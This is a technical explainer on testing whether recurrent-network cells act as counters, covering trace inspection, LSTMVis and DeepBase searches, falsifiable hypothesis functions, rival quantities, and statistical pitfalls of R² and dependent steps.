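- Cell 4 is less clear. It is positive if the string consists of b's only, apart from a possible final a. Otherwise it tends to be higher for shorter strings and for strings with more b's.

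If these readings are right, the first four strings from the earlier table should give roughly these values:

| String | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aabb | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| aaaabbbb | −8 | 0 | 4 |
| bbaa | −4 | 1 | below 1 |
| aaab | −4 | −2 | 3 |

Cell 1 changes only with the length, as a position tracker should. The odd rules for cells 2 and 3 make more sense given that the network reads each string backwards, a common practice at the time. It reads the a's at the beginning of a string last, so cell 3 in effect counts a's and resets at every b. The extra 1 in cell 2 means that an a has no effect if it is the first letter read. Plotting the traces in written order would make both cells much harder to interpret.

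Cell 1 explains the length of the output. Shi and colleagues followed it through the string "ababbb" and found that its value fell by about 1 for each letter read, then rose by about 1 for each letter written. When the value returned to zero, the probability of the end-of-string marker rose sharply and the network stopped.

This hypothesis also accounts for the network's mistakes. On new strings of up to 14 letters, it sometimes confused an a with a b but never got the length wrong, as expected if one cell handles the length and others handle the letters. Given 28 b's, it wrote only 27. The authors attribute this to steps that are not exactly 1. A difference of less than 4 percent between the steps up and down would be enough to cause it.

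The interpretations of the four cells come from inspecting plots, and words such as "approximate" leave room for exceptions. The network is small enough that someone could check these interpretations on every string up to a chosen length. In the full translation network studied next, which had 1,000 units per layer, no single unit tracked the length perfectly.

### What the gates add

A trace shows when a cell's value changes, but not why it stays constant. In an LSTM, the value can stay constant at some symbol because the input gate is closed or because the candidate value is close to 0. In *Exploring LSTMs* (2017), Edwin Chen plotted the gates next to the cells of small networks and could tell these two causes apart.

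Chen's first network had ten cells and learned strings such as "aaaaaXbbbbb", with up to ten a's and equally many b's. Cell 2 seemed to count both the a's and the b's. Its input gate and candidate value were fairly constant within each half of the string, as a fixed counting step requires. The network still worked somewhat beyond the training range, but it produced only 18 b's after 19 a's.

In the second task, the a's had X's mixed in and a Y marked where the b's should start, as in "aaXaXaaYbbbbb". The network had to produce one b for each a and ignore the X's. Cell 20 rose until the Y and then fell until the string ended, like a counter of the b's still to be written. Its input gate closed at the X's while the candidate value stayed fully active, so the gate alone kept the X's out of the count. The hand-worked cell ignored the b's in "aabab" with the same settings.

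The forget gate can help identify resets. Another of Chen's networks, shown in a version of the post on TOPBOTS, has to remember an opening "A" through a run of x's and then write "a". The forget gate of the cell shown stays open during the x's and closes when the network is about to write the letter. If a line-length cell resets by clearing its old value, its forget gate should also close at every line break.

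Chen also found a cell that a search for slopes would miss. Cell 10 in the second network was active only at the Y, but its value there depended on the number of a's. For strings with the same number of a's, the values were identical or within 0.1 percent of each other. The cell is not a counter as defined here because it does not change at each a, so it must get the number from other cells. To find such a cell, the researcher has to compare activations at the same symbol across strings with different numbers of a's, as Shi and colleagues did at the end of their strings.

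### Drawing the hypothesis next to the trace

In all these cases, readers had to imagine what a perfect counter would look like. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) added one to the plot. The paper's hardest counting task used six types of brackets, mixed freely as long as each type balanced on its own. For example, "([())]" is a valid string with two types. The depth of the round brackets (the number still open) goes 1, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, and the depth of the square brackets goes 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. At each step, the network had to predict every symbol that could come next, so it needed to know which of the six depths were above zero.

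Researchers trained LSTMs with eight cells on 30,000 strings of 2 to 50 brackets. For one of these networks, they plotted the cells as solid lines and the true depth of each of the six bracket types as dashed lines. Six of the eight cells ran parallel to the depths, one cell for each type. This is better evidence than a single suggestive trace because the depths rise and fall at different times, so a cell that followed the wrong type would stand out. The comparison was still visual. The researchers also chose networks with full test accuracy for their plots, so the plots do not show how often training leads to this arrangement.

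In some networks, certain cells counted the length of the input instead of the bracket depth. On a string that begins with many opening brackets, such a cell looks like a depth counter until the brackets start to close. The comparison therefore needs a string whose depth rises and falls several times.

Suzgun and colleagues also trained a single-cell LSTM on strings with one type of bracket. The cell's value rose at each opening bracket and fell at each closing one. With only one cell, they did not have to select which to examine.

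Their plots of a network that failed are less convincing as evidence of counting. When two types of brackets must be properly nested, so that "([)]" is not allowed, a network has to remember the order in which they opened, which counters cannot store. None of the LSTMs learned to do this. The authors plotted one LSTM's activations on a repetitive string and on a more deeply nested one, noticed periodic patterns, and suggested that it was attempting "a complex counting strategy". But they did not specify what it might be counting, so there was no predicted count to compare with the traces.

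### Searching a dataset for the same pattern

Hand-picked strings are of limited use when a network has hundreds of cells and has learned from ordinary text. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, an interactive tool that starts from one example and looks for others like it. It can display the cells, the gates or h, and its developers found the cells easiest to work with.

The tool draws every cell's trace as a line above the text. An early prototype used rows of coloured squares, but its designers found that this did not scale well to many cells, that colour showed values poorly, and that neighbouring rows looked related even though their order was arbitrary. The user selects a span of text, for example "a little prince", and sets a threshold. The tool then picks out the cells that are at or above the threshold at every step of the span. The user can also require cells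 to be below the threshold just before or just after the span, which removes those that are high all the time.

The tool then searches the dataset for other spans in which the same cells are on. It ranks these spans by how many of the selected cells are on throughout, and breaks ties in favour of spans with fewer additional cells on. It shows the 50 best matches, one per row, and the user can add annotations such as parts of speech or nesting depth. If the matches share the property the user had in mind, the user keeps the hypothesis for now. If they share a different property, or none, the user changes the hypothesis or drops it.

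One test used an artificial language of nested parentheses, at most four deep, with digits that give the current depth. The traces changed mostly at the parentheses. Several cells were on at the selected text "(4", the beginning of a span at depth four. A search for other places where these cells were on found more depth-four spans of various lengths, so the cells do not depend on the span's length.

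This result does not show that the cells are counters. At a threshold of 0.9, a cell that takes the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 at depths one to four is on in the same places as a cell that is 1 at depth four and 0 elsewhere. A threshold of 0.4 would separate them, because the first cell would also be on at depths two and three. For a suspected counter, it therefore makes sense to repeat the search at several thresholds and to look at the traces as well as the matches.

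The ranking retrieves spans where the cells are on, so it will show places where a cell is active when the hypothesis says it should not be. Places where the cell should be active but is not will rarely appear in the top 50. To find those, the user has to start from the text, for example by searching for line endings and checking the cell at each one.

Strobelt and colleagues say their tool "cannot confirm or deny" a hypothesis. When they selected a noun phrase while studying a network trained on newspaper text, almost all the matches were noun phrases too. They then computed, outside the tool, the set of active cells for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated dataset, and the two groups separated. They report that networks with more than 500 cells are hard to analyse as a whole. In text and biological data, they rarely found single cells with a clear meaning, apart from those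 for quotation marks, brackets and commas. Such cells were easier to find in a network trained on the chords of pop songs, which repeat more regularly.

### How chosen examples mislead

A reasonable choice of examples can easily lead to the wrong hypothesis, as happened with another of Chen's networks, which had to copy three letters, as in "baaXbaa". To find the cells that stored the letters, Chen compared the network's hidden values at the X for different strings, and hidden value 20 seemed to distinguish the strings that began with b. But at the X, the next letter to write is the first letter of the string, so "the string began with b" and "the next letter is b" predict the same thing. When Chen looked at whole strings, the value was active whenever the next letter was b. The two hypotheses differ at the second c in "cbaXcba", where the next letter is b but the string began with c.

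A whole dataset can be too narrow in the same way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early transformer. For one neuron, the top sentences from a set of online questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and those from novels fitted neither pattern.

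Two annotators also looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set held the sentences that most activated a neuron or direction, or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for single neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the neurons, and 14 percent of the randomly drawn sets. A readable pattern therefore showed that the sentences had something in common, but gave no reason to think that the single neuron was special. *War and Peace*, with its uniform lines, is an even narrower sample than any of these datasets. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that top examples are only correlational evidence about what makes a component active.

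When a network has many cells, some may also look like counters by chance. Suppose a cell has nothing to do with the input and its values at five steps come in random order. The chance that they steadily rise or steadily fall is 2 in 120, so about ten of 600 such cells would look like counters. Smooth slopes over a short passage are even more common in real cells, which change more gradually because the forget gate carries over part of the old value. Longer recordings help, and so does testing the chosen cell on sequences that weren't used to choose it.

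*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which standard statistics indicated activity related to human emotions in a dead salmon's brain scan. The paper collects cases in which methods for explaining neural networks gave plausible results for networks with random weights, and it recommends a further control: running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. For counters, this would mean searching the copy's cells for slopes and resets on the same text. If the best cell there looks almost as good as the one in the trained network, the trace is weak evidence that training produced a counter.

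A network may not rely on a cell even if that cell follows the count. In an LSTM with 20 hidden units, Grant and colleagues saw two units whose traces visibly rose and fell with the number of items. They copied both units' values from one sequence into another, which should have transferred the count if these two units held it. The network then produced the correct number of items in only 39.9 percent of trials, and its errors showed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one.

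## Stating the hypothesis so that it can fail

The claim "this cell counts characters" is hard to prove wrong. If the cell's activation doesn't follow a straight line, a researcher can say that the cell counts approximately, and if it fails on indented lines, that it counts only in prose. The claim also doesn't specify whether spaces count, what happens at a line break, or how far off the cell may be. Before scoring anything, the researcher has to write down the value the cell should hold at every step and which result would refute the claim.

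Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, strengthen a sample hypothesis in stages. The first version, that neurons selective for some feature are "the foundation" of a network's function, can't be refuted because nobody can say what the alternative would look like. The next version, that such neurons exist, could be refuted, but confirming it would mean little because some would turn up by chance. A better version predicts the result of an experiment, that switching these neurons off should lower accuracy. The strongest version also predicts how the size of the effect should vary and states what a rival hypothesis would predict. For a suspected counter, the strongest version specifies a function, an error limit and a list of other functions that must do worse.

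### The general form

Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBase*, gave such functions a general form. DeepBase is a program that compares the units of a trained network with hypotheses supplied by its user. It needs three things:

```
u(d) = (u_1, ..., u_n)    the values of one unit at the n symbols of record d
h(d) = (h_1, ..., h_n)    the values the hypothesis gives for the same symbols
l(U, h, D)                a score for each unit in the group U, one for the
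                          whole group, or both, over the dataset D
```

The hypothesis function h may be any program that returns exactly one number per symbol, so that its output lines up with any unit's values. The measure l could be a correlation, computed separately for each unit, or the accuracy of a classifier that uses the whole group of units. DeepBase compares h with every unit it is given, so the user does not have to pick a promising cell first.

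The paper's main example is a network that completes database queries. For the query "SELECT 1 FROM a", the hypothesis that a unit detects the keyword SELECT returns 1 for the first six characters and 0 for the rest. The hypothesis that a unit counts characters returns 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 15.

The keyword function looks ahead, because it returns 1 at the S of SELECT, before the rest of the word has appeared. At that point, a unit in a network that reads from left to right can at best predict that SELECT is coming. A hypothesis about a counter should therefore be a loop that reads one symbol at a time and uses no later symbols. Sellam and colleagues also include hypotheses of this form. In their method, any program that loops over the symbols can supply a hypothesis, and its prediction after each symbol is the value of one of its variables, which for a counter is the count.

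### A line-length cell, written out

For a cell like the one that Karpathy and colleagues found, the loop is short:

```
function predict(text):
    count = 0
    for each character ch in text:
        if ch is a line break:
            count = 0
        else:
            count = count + 1
        output OFFSET + SCALE * count
```

Suppose OFFSET is 0.9 and SCALE is −0.01. For the text "ab", a line break and "cde", the function returns 0.89, 0.88, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87. The code settles some of the choices that the English sentence left open, and the others have to be stated next to it:

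| To be fixed | Choice for this cell | What the choice excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Event | any character except a line break | counting words, or counting a tab as eight columns |
| Reset | at the line break itself | resetting one step later, or at a full stop |
| Starting value | count 0 after each break | carrying part of the old count into the new line |
| Scale and offset | one pair of numbers for the whole text | a different slope for each line |
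| Steps covered | from the first line break on, in lines of up to 200 characters | explaining away a failure on long lines |
| Allowed error | half a character, or 0.005 in cell value | a smooth decay |
| Refuted if | over 1 percent of steps in new text exceed the allowed error, or a rival fits as well | falling back on "approximately" |

The event being counted needs a careful definition even when its name seems clear. Gurnee and colleagues define the character count as the number of characters since the last line break, including those of the current token. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and may be a whole word, so their count can jump by ten in one step. The same definition gives a different function for a network that reads one character at a time.

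A small mistake about the reset can make a perfect counter look poor. Suppose every line has 70 characters and a break, and the cell counts the break as the last character of the old line. The cell then holds 71 at the break, where the function above gives 0, but matches the function everywhere else. That one step in 71 lowers R² from 1 to 0.84. Plotting the errors by position in the line would reveal the cause.

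The starting value matters because an LSTM's cells normally begin at 0. A cell that returns to 0.9 at each line break may therefore behave differently on the first line, before any break has set it, so the hypothesis in the table doesn't cover that line. A text that begins in the middle of a line raises the same problem, since neither the network nor the function has any information about how many characters came before.

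The scale has to be estimated from data, because nothing in training favors steps of 1. In *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018), one coordinate of an LSTM's state fell by about 0.4 at each a of a^n b^n. The researcher can estimate the scale and offset on some lines and then keep them fixed. Fitting a new pair for every line would make the test too easy to pass, because a cell that always fell from 0.9 to 0.2 between one break and the next, however long the line, would fit each line perfectly without counting characters. The prediction must also be about c itself, not tanh(c).

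The allowed error is easier to judge in characters than as an R². For counts from 1 to 100, a typical (root-mean-square) error of half a character gives an R² of 0.9997. A seemingly strict threshold of 0.99 would allow a typical error of almost three characters.

A network with a known mechanism can show whether the test is strict enough. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) describes a hand-built LSTM whose single cell adds v = tanh(u) at each a and subtracts v at each b, where u is a chosen number. With u = 0.5, the cell holds 0.46 times the difference between the two counts. On this network, the function "a's minus b's" should pass and "a's read" should fail. If both pass, the error limit is too loose or the strings are too alike. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends such trials and suggests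 asking how likely a method is to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent.

### Rival hypotheses

Several other quantities produce traces like a counter's on ordinary data. On "aaaa", the counts of items read, items left, a's, a's minus b's, and items since the last delimiter all change by exactly 1 per item. A smoothly decaying cell may look similar. The table gives the predictions of all six on some other short strings, with "/" as the delimiter. The decaying cell's value halves at each letter and returns to 1 at the delimiter.

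| What the cell tracks | Trace on "aab" | Trace on "a/a" | After the second a of "aa" and of "aaaa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items read | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Items left | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0 and 2 |
| a's read | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 2 and 2 |
| a's minus b's | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Items since the last delimiter | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Nothing (smooth decay) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

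A counter may have any scale and offset, so a string can distinguish two hypotheses only if neither predicted trace is a linear function of the other. If the hypotheses predict 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 0, the string can't distinguish them, because the second trace is 3 minus the first.

The string "aab" separates 12 of the 15 possible pairs. It doesn't separate items read, items left and items since the last delimiter from one another. Adding a delimiter, as in "a/a", separates items since the last delimiter from the other two. To separate items read from items left, the researcher has to compare strings of different lengths, such as "aa" and "aaaa".

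A cell that decays by 1 percent per item takes almost equal steps on "aab", so distinguishing it from a counter requires a run of a hundred or more a's. The best GRU in *Counting in Language with RNNs* is a trained network of this sort. It solved a^n b^n at n = 14, as the LSTM did, but its steps were unequal, and according to the paper they should become negligible at large n.

These rivals are realistic. In the bracket networks of Suzgun and colleagues, some cells tracked bracket depth and others tracked input length. In running text, lines with many short words and lines with few long ones serve the same purpose as "aab", because they distinguish a count of characters from a count of words.

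A cell may also respond to a symbol that accompanies the count. Sellam and colleagues encountered this in the bracket language used by Strobelt and colleagues, in which digits name the current depth. They trained a network of 16 units with an extra penalty that pushed four of them to match the hypothesis "the depth is 4". They then replaced a digit 4 either with another digit, which leaves the depth unchanged, or with an opening bracket, which changes it. A unit that followed the depth should have reacted more to the bracket. The reactions were indistinguishable, which suggested that the units had learned to recognise the character 4.

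### Why a count of a's looks like position

A cell that counts one common symbol can easily be mistaken for one that tracks position. Suppose a cell perfectly counts the a's in random strings of T letters, where each letter is an a with probability p. Let A be the count at a randomly chosen step t. The average of A given t is pt, so pt is also the best straight-line prediction of the cell's value from position.

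A varies for two reasons. Later steps have more a's, which contributes a variance of p²Var(t). Strings also differ by chance: at a given step t, the number of a's has a variance of p(1 − p)t, which averages p(1 − p)E[t] over all steps, where E[t] is the mean of t. The line accounts only for the first part, so

```
R² = p² Var(t) / (p² Var(t) + p(1 − p) E[t])
```

The steps from 1 to 100 have a mean of 50.5 and a variance of 833.25. If a and b are equally likely, p is 1/2 and R² = 208.3/(208.3 + 12.6) = 0.943. A cell that ignores every b, about half of its input, therefore still scores 0.94 as a position tracker.

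For steps 1 to T, the mean is (T + 1)/2 and the variance (T² − 1)/12, which reduces the formula to

```
R² = p(T − 1) / (p(T − 1) + 6(1 − p))
```

| Length of string | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.99 | more than 0.99 |

The false hypothesis looks better on longer strings, even for a rare symbol, although its errors grow. With fair letters, the line's typical error is 3.6 letters for strings of 100 and 11 for strings of 1,000, so an error limit of half a letter would refute the hypothesis at both lengths.

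The researcher can also choose data that break the link. Drawing a new p for each string, anywhere between 0 and 1, lowers the false score on strings of 100 letters from 0.94 to 0.42. Another way is to compare many strings at the same step. After 100 fair letters, a position tracker must hold the same value in every string, while the count of a's varies with a standard deviation of 5. Looking at the changes from one step to the next is even more direct, because position can't explain why the cell changes at each a but not at each b.

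A similar confound affects current tests of language models. An auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder extracts patterns, called features, from a model's activity, and researchers often describe in words what activates each one. To score a description, they have a language model read it and judge whether the marked tokens in short excerpts fit. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Xupeng Chen, 2026) examined a public collection in which 91 percent of the excerpts that activated a feature did so most strongly on the middle token. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over fitting and non-fitting excerpts. The language models reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the collection's code, but a rule that used only the number of marks did almost as well.

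Chen recommends reporting the score of the best such rule beside the score of any explanation. For a suspected counter, this would mean reporting the R² for position alone beside that for the count. An R² of 0.95 for the count is unimpressive if position alone gets 0.94.

### Why fixed-length data cannot tell items read from items left

If every sequence has T items, then the number left is T minus the number read. Any line fitted to the number of items read can be rewritten as a line in the number left:

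```
α + βt = (α + βT) − β(T − t)
```

The two lines give the same predictions, so their R² is always identical. More sequences of the same length will not change that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of problem, in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well, non-identifiability.

The problem arises in an experiment by Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*. They trained an LSTM with 100 hidden units to read 300 words and then name the middle one. A linear formula using the whole cell state predicted the number of words read with an R² of 0.998, and the two best single cells scored 0.919 and 0.901. The traces of these two cells rose steadily up to the middle word and then fell to nearly 0. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network counts the words read. The rising part of the traces also fits a cell that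 tracks how many words remain until the middle word, or until the end of the sequence.

Because of the prefix property, no cell in this network can hold the true number of words left. A cell could hold the number that would be left if every input had 300 words, but that cell is just a counter that starts at 300 and goes down by 1 with each word. For this network, "words read" and "words left out of 300" describe the same function.

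We can distinguish a cell that counts the characters read from one that tracks the characters left when the network can infer the line length, as it can from earlier lines of text wrapped at a constant width. At the 20th character of a line, a cell that tracks the characters left should be at 30 if the width is 50 and at 60 if it is 80. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents both quantities, so other networks may use both too.

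The two cells in the memory experiment also show why a hypothesis must specify the steps it covers. Suppose a cell counts perfectly up to the target, the middle (151st) word, and then stays at 0. Over all 300 steps, its R² with position is only 0.20, and the fitted line slopes downwards. The reported 0.919 was therefore presumably computed over the rising part, where it would correspond to a typical error of about 12 words. That error is too large for a cell that had to pick out the target on its own.

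### Revising the hypothesis

First hypotheses are often wrong, and correcting them is a normal part of the work. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with the first probes they trained, which were simple models that estimate a quantity from a network's activity. They later realised they had been looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width.

Correcting a hypothesis on the same data that will test it can let a false hypothesis pass. Suppose the line-length function fails on lines with tabs, so the researcher counts each tab as eight characters. It then fails after blank lines, so the researcher excludes those. After several such repairs the function fits the text well, but the fit is no longer evidence that the function is right, because the researcher chose each repair to improve the fit. If 20 false versions each had an independent 5 percent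 chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 64 percent. Searching over many cells raises the chance of a false pass further.

The remedy is to divide the data into two parts before starting. One part is for looking at traces, revising the function and fitting its scale and offset. The other stays closed until the researcher has written down the function, the error limit and the result that would refute the hypothesis, a practice known as preregistration. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of networks trained on fluid flows, enforced this with software for some of its test sets. Its code opened those sets only if the plan was on record and unchanged. A fixed script opened each test set once.

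Fixing the pass mark in advance also prevents researchers from retreating to a weaker claim. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes this argument for research on transformers and attributes three of its most useful results to failures that its pass marks had made clear. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of a language model's features, the result was the opposite of the prediction, and nobody could reinterpret it as a success because the decision rule was already fixed. Similarly, a line-length cell that is off by three characters has failed a test with a limit of half a character. "It roughly tracks line length" may still be true, but it is a new hypothesis that needs its own error limit, its own rivals, and text that the researcher has not yet used.

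This takes almost no effort for artificial languages, since a program can generate new strings after every revision. A novel or a code base contains a limited amount of text, and it is better to set aside whole chapters or files than scattered lines, because neighbouring lines tend to have the same width, indentation and subject.

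## Scoring the hypothesis over a whole dataset

Once the researcher has written down the hypothesis function and the error limit, a program can compare the function with the cell at every step of the test text. This may cover millions of steps, whereas a plot covers a few hundred. The program produces a score and a list of the steps where the cell differed from the function by more than the limit. The list is often more useful than the score.

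### The procedure

The researcher runs the trained network over both parts of the data and stores every cell's value at every step, together with the item just read. For a single cell the rest is short:

```
fitting part:   choose OFFSET and SCALE to minimise the sum of
                (c_t − OFFSET − SCALE × count_t)²
scoring part:   estimate_t = (c_t − OFFSET) / SCALE
                error_t    = estimate_t − count_t
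then:           sort the steps by the size of error_t and read the worst
```

Here count_t is the hypothesis function's count at step t. Dividing by SCALE converts the cell's values into counts, so an error of 2 means two characters, regardless of how much the cell's value changes per character.

Programs often cut a long text into windows and clear the network's state at the start of each one. If so, the score for a line-length cell should exclude the steps before the first line break in each window.

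R² can fall below 0 on the scoring part because the line is not refitted there. Suppose a cell drops by 0.01 per character in the fitting part and by 0.02 in the scoring part. A new line through the scoring data would fit perfectly, but with the old scale every estimate is twice the true count, and R² is about −3.1 for counts from 1 to 100. The low score is appropriate because the hypothesis requires one scale for the whole text.

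The last step is to read the worst errors and look for what they share. If most of the 50 worst errors are in lines with a tab, the cell probably doesn't treat tabs as the function does. If they are all near the ends of long lines, a leak is more likely.

### Storage and running time

The stored values take up a lot of space when a network has many cells. Sellam and colleagues give the example of 128 units and a text of 6.2 million characters, which at four bytes per value comes to about 3.1 gigabytes. Storing the values of a single suspected cell for the same text takes only 25 megabytes.

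Their program DeepBase avoids storing everything by reading the data in blocks of 512 records, updating the scores after each block, and stopping when the scores have settled. In the main benchmark, it compared 512 units with 190 hypotheses about database queries, over 29,696 windows of 30 characters. Across the settings tested, DeepBase was on average 72 times as fast as a plain Python program (at most 96 times) and 200 times as fast as a version that ran inside a database (at most 419 times). The slowest run took 10.3 minutes. For correlations, most of the speedup came from stopping early.

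Stopping early works well for discarding cells but poorly for confirming a counter. By default, DeepBase stops when it has estimated a correlation to within 0.025, at 95 percent confidence. A correlation of 0.975 corresponds to an R² of 0.95, so a perfect counter and a mediocre one can fall within the same margin. The few cells that remain after a quick search should be scored on the full dataset.

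Running the network can take longer than computing the statistics. When Sellam and colleagues repeated an earlier study of how a translation network represents parts of speech, the whole analysis took 55 minutes, including 38 minutes to extract the unit values. Once they had stored those values, all the further passes over the data took about 7 minutes. Storing the values therefore saves time when comparing several hypotheses.

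In the same English–German network, a search by correlation found units for full stops and commas, and one unit that tracked sentence length.

### A translation network with 1,000 cells per layer

Shi and colleagues made the most detailed early measurement of this kind, using a full-size translation network they trained on about 12 million pairs of English and French sentences. The part that reads English had two layers of 1,000 LSTM cells. After each word of the test sentences, they recorded all the cell values and the number of words read so far, which gave 143,379 observations.

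A linear formula using all 1,000 cells of a layer predicted the number of words with an R² of 0.990 in the first layer and 0.981 in the second. The best single cell in the second layer, number 109, reached an R² of 0.894.

The paper then tried three methods for finding small groups of cells that together predict the length well. The first took the ten cells with the highest individual R². The second, a greedy search, started with the best cell and kept adding whichever cell raised the group's R² most. The third, a beam search, did the same but kept several promising groups at each size, so it could drop a cell that had looked good earlier.

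| Ten cells chosen by | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Individual R² | 0.868 | 0.947 |
| Greedy search | 0.968 | 0.957 |
| Beam search | 0.969 | 0.958 |

As a group, the ten first-layer cells with the best individual scores do much worse than the ten that greedy search found. Cells that each track the length well may all make the same errors, so combining them may help little. A cell with a modest individual score can add more if it corrects the others' errors.

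In the second layer, adding cell 334 to cell 109 raised R² from 0.894 to 0.936. Further cells raised it less, to 0.942 with three cells, 0.947 with four and 0.955 with seven. Four well-chosen cells did as well as the ten with the best individual scores. The best group of six included cell 928 but the best group of seven did not, a change that a greedy search could not make.

The paper doesn't mention separate data for scoring, but overfitting can't explain figures like these. If the observations were independent, 1,000 cells unrelated to length would be expected to reach an R² of only about 0.007 (1,000/143,378). The paper also doesn't report how often the estimated length was exactly right, which is a more serious gap. A good fit from a whole layer also doesn't show whether any one cell is a counter.

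### What a high R² hides

R² can be converted into an error in words if we know how widely the true counts are spread:

```
typical error = (standard deviation of the counts) × √(1 − R²)
```

Suppose the word positions in the translation data have a standard deviation of 10. If the errors follow a normal distribution, rounding each estimate to the nearest whole number gives the exact count this often:

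| Predictor | R² | Typical error, in words | Exact after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 109 | 0.894 | 3.3 | 12% |
| Cells 109 and 334 | 0.936 | 2.5 | 16% |
| Best ten cells, second layer | 0.958 | 2.0 | 19% |
| Whole second layer | 0.981 | 1.4 | 28% |
| Whole first layer | 0.990 | 1.0 | 38% |
| (for comparison) | 0.999 | 0.3 | 89% |

So even the whole first layer, with an R² of 0.990, would give the exact count only 38 percent of the time, though it would be within one word 87 percent of the time. To give the exact count 99 percent of the time, it would need an R² of about 0.9996.

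R² is an even weaker measure of exactness when the errors are not normally distributed. A cell that is exactly right at 99 percent of steps and off by 10 at the rest also has an R² of 0.99 on these data. That cell may be a good counter that fails on one rare symbol, whereas a cell that is usually off by about one word does not count exactly anywhere.

R² can also be higher when the errors are larger, because it depends on the spread of the counts. One example is the LSTM that Liu and colleagues trained to recall the middle word of a 300-word sequence. They trained it on newspaper text and tested it on random sequences of the 100 rarest words in the vocabulary, so it couldn't succeed by guessing common words. With 50 hidden units, networks trained on real text recalled the middle word perfectly from sequences of up to 160 words, while those trained on uniformly random words did so only up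 to 10 words. They then examined a network with 100 units, trained on real text, that recalled the middle word perfectly at 300 words.

Its whole cell state had an R² of 0.998, higher than either layer of the translation network. But every input had 300 words, and the positions from 1 to 300 have a standard deviation of 86.6. If the score covers all of them, the typical error is 3.9 words, and rounding the prediction gives the exact position about 10 percent of the time. If it covers only the steps up to the middle word, the typical error is 1.9 words, and rounding is exact about 20 percent of the time. The best single cells were much less accurate.

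Inputs of one length also make a whole-state score easy to raise because the true count at a given step is the same in every sequence. Any cells that change smoothly over time can therefore be combined into something close to a straight line. Take two leaking cells, with forget gates of 0.99 and 0.98, that add the same amount at every item. Over 100 steps, their R² values with position are about 0.98 and 0.94. A linear formula that uses both has an R² above 0.999, because the bend in one trace cancels most of the bend in the other. Neither cell is an accurate counter over that range, and with 100 cells the formula can combine far more curves.

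### Exact matches and the pattern of errors

A report on a suspected counter should give the share of steps where the rounded estimate equals the count. It should also give the share of sequences with no errors, since a single error may put a line break in the wrong place. If 99 percent of steps were right and errors were independent, only about half of 70-character lines would have no errors.

In a real counter the errors aren't independent, because a missed item leaves the count wrong until the next reset. If a line-length cell ignores tabs, all 70 steps of a 70-character line that starts with a tab are off by one. A list of the wrong steps would contain one tab and 69 other characters, so the errors would seem to come from those 69. One can find the cause by taking only the steps where the error changes and grouping them by the item just read.

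Averaging the errors separately for each count can reveal a leak even when R² is high. For example, when a straight line is fitted to the first 100 steps of the cell with a forget gate of 0.99, R² is 0.98 and the typical error is 3.7 counts. The estimates are about 9 too low at the start, 4 too high in the middle and 7 too low at the end. A cell with random errors could have the same R², but its average error would be close to 0 at every count.

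The direction of the fit affects this breakdown. Shi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both predicted the count from the cells. For a single cell, this gives the same R² as predicting the cell from the count, but it pulls the estimated counts towards the average. If R² is 0.894, the average position is 20 and the cell's values scatter evenly around a straight line, the estimate for the 40th word would be about 38. Long counts would then look too low even if the cell had no leak. The procedure above avoids this by predicting the cell's value from the count and then inverting the fitted line.

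### Chance finds and steps that are not independent

DeepBase's main benchmark compares 97,280 pairs of a unit and a hypothesis. If none of the pairs were related, about 4,900 would still pass a test at the usual 5 percent level by chance. Sellam and colleagues warn of this.

With enough independent data, luck alone can't produce a high R². Among 1,000 unrelated cells and 143,379 independent observations, the best would typically stay below 0.0001. But the steps of a sequence are not independent. A cell that keeps 99 percent of its value at each step has almost the same value as a moment ago, and so does a count. When two unrelated series each have a correlation of ρ between one step and the next, and this correlation dies away geometrically, n steps are worth roughly

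```
n × (1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²)
```

independent observations. For ρ = 0.99 that is one for every hundred steps. A recording of 2,000 steps is then worth about 20 observations, and the best of 1,000 unrelated cells can be expected to reach an R² of nearly 0.5.

Overlapping windows add to the problem by repeating the same text. In DeepBase's benchmark, each window starts five characters after the previous one, so most characters appear in six windows. The 890,880 values recorded for each unit therefore come from about 148,000 places in the text. DeepBase shuffles the steps before scoring them, which keeps an early estimate from depending on their order but doesn't add independent data.

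Treating each sequence as the unit of evidence is safer than treating each step as one. We can estimate a score's uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole sequences at random with replacement and recomputing the score. The spread of these scores reflects how much sequences differ from one another.

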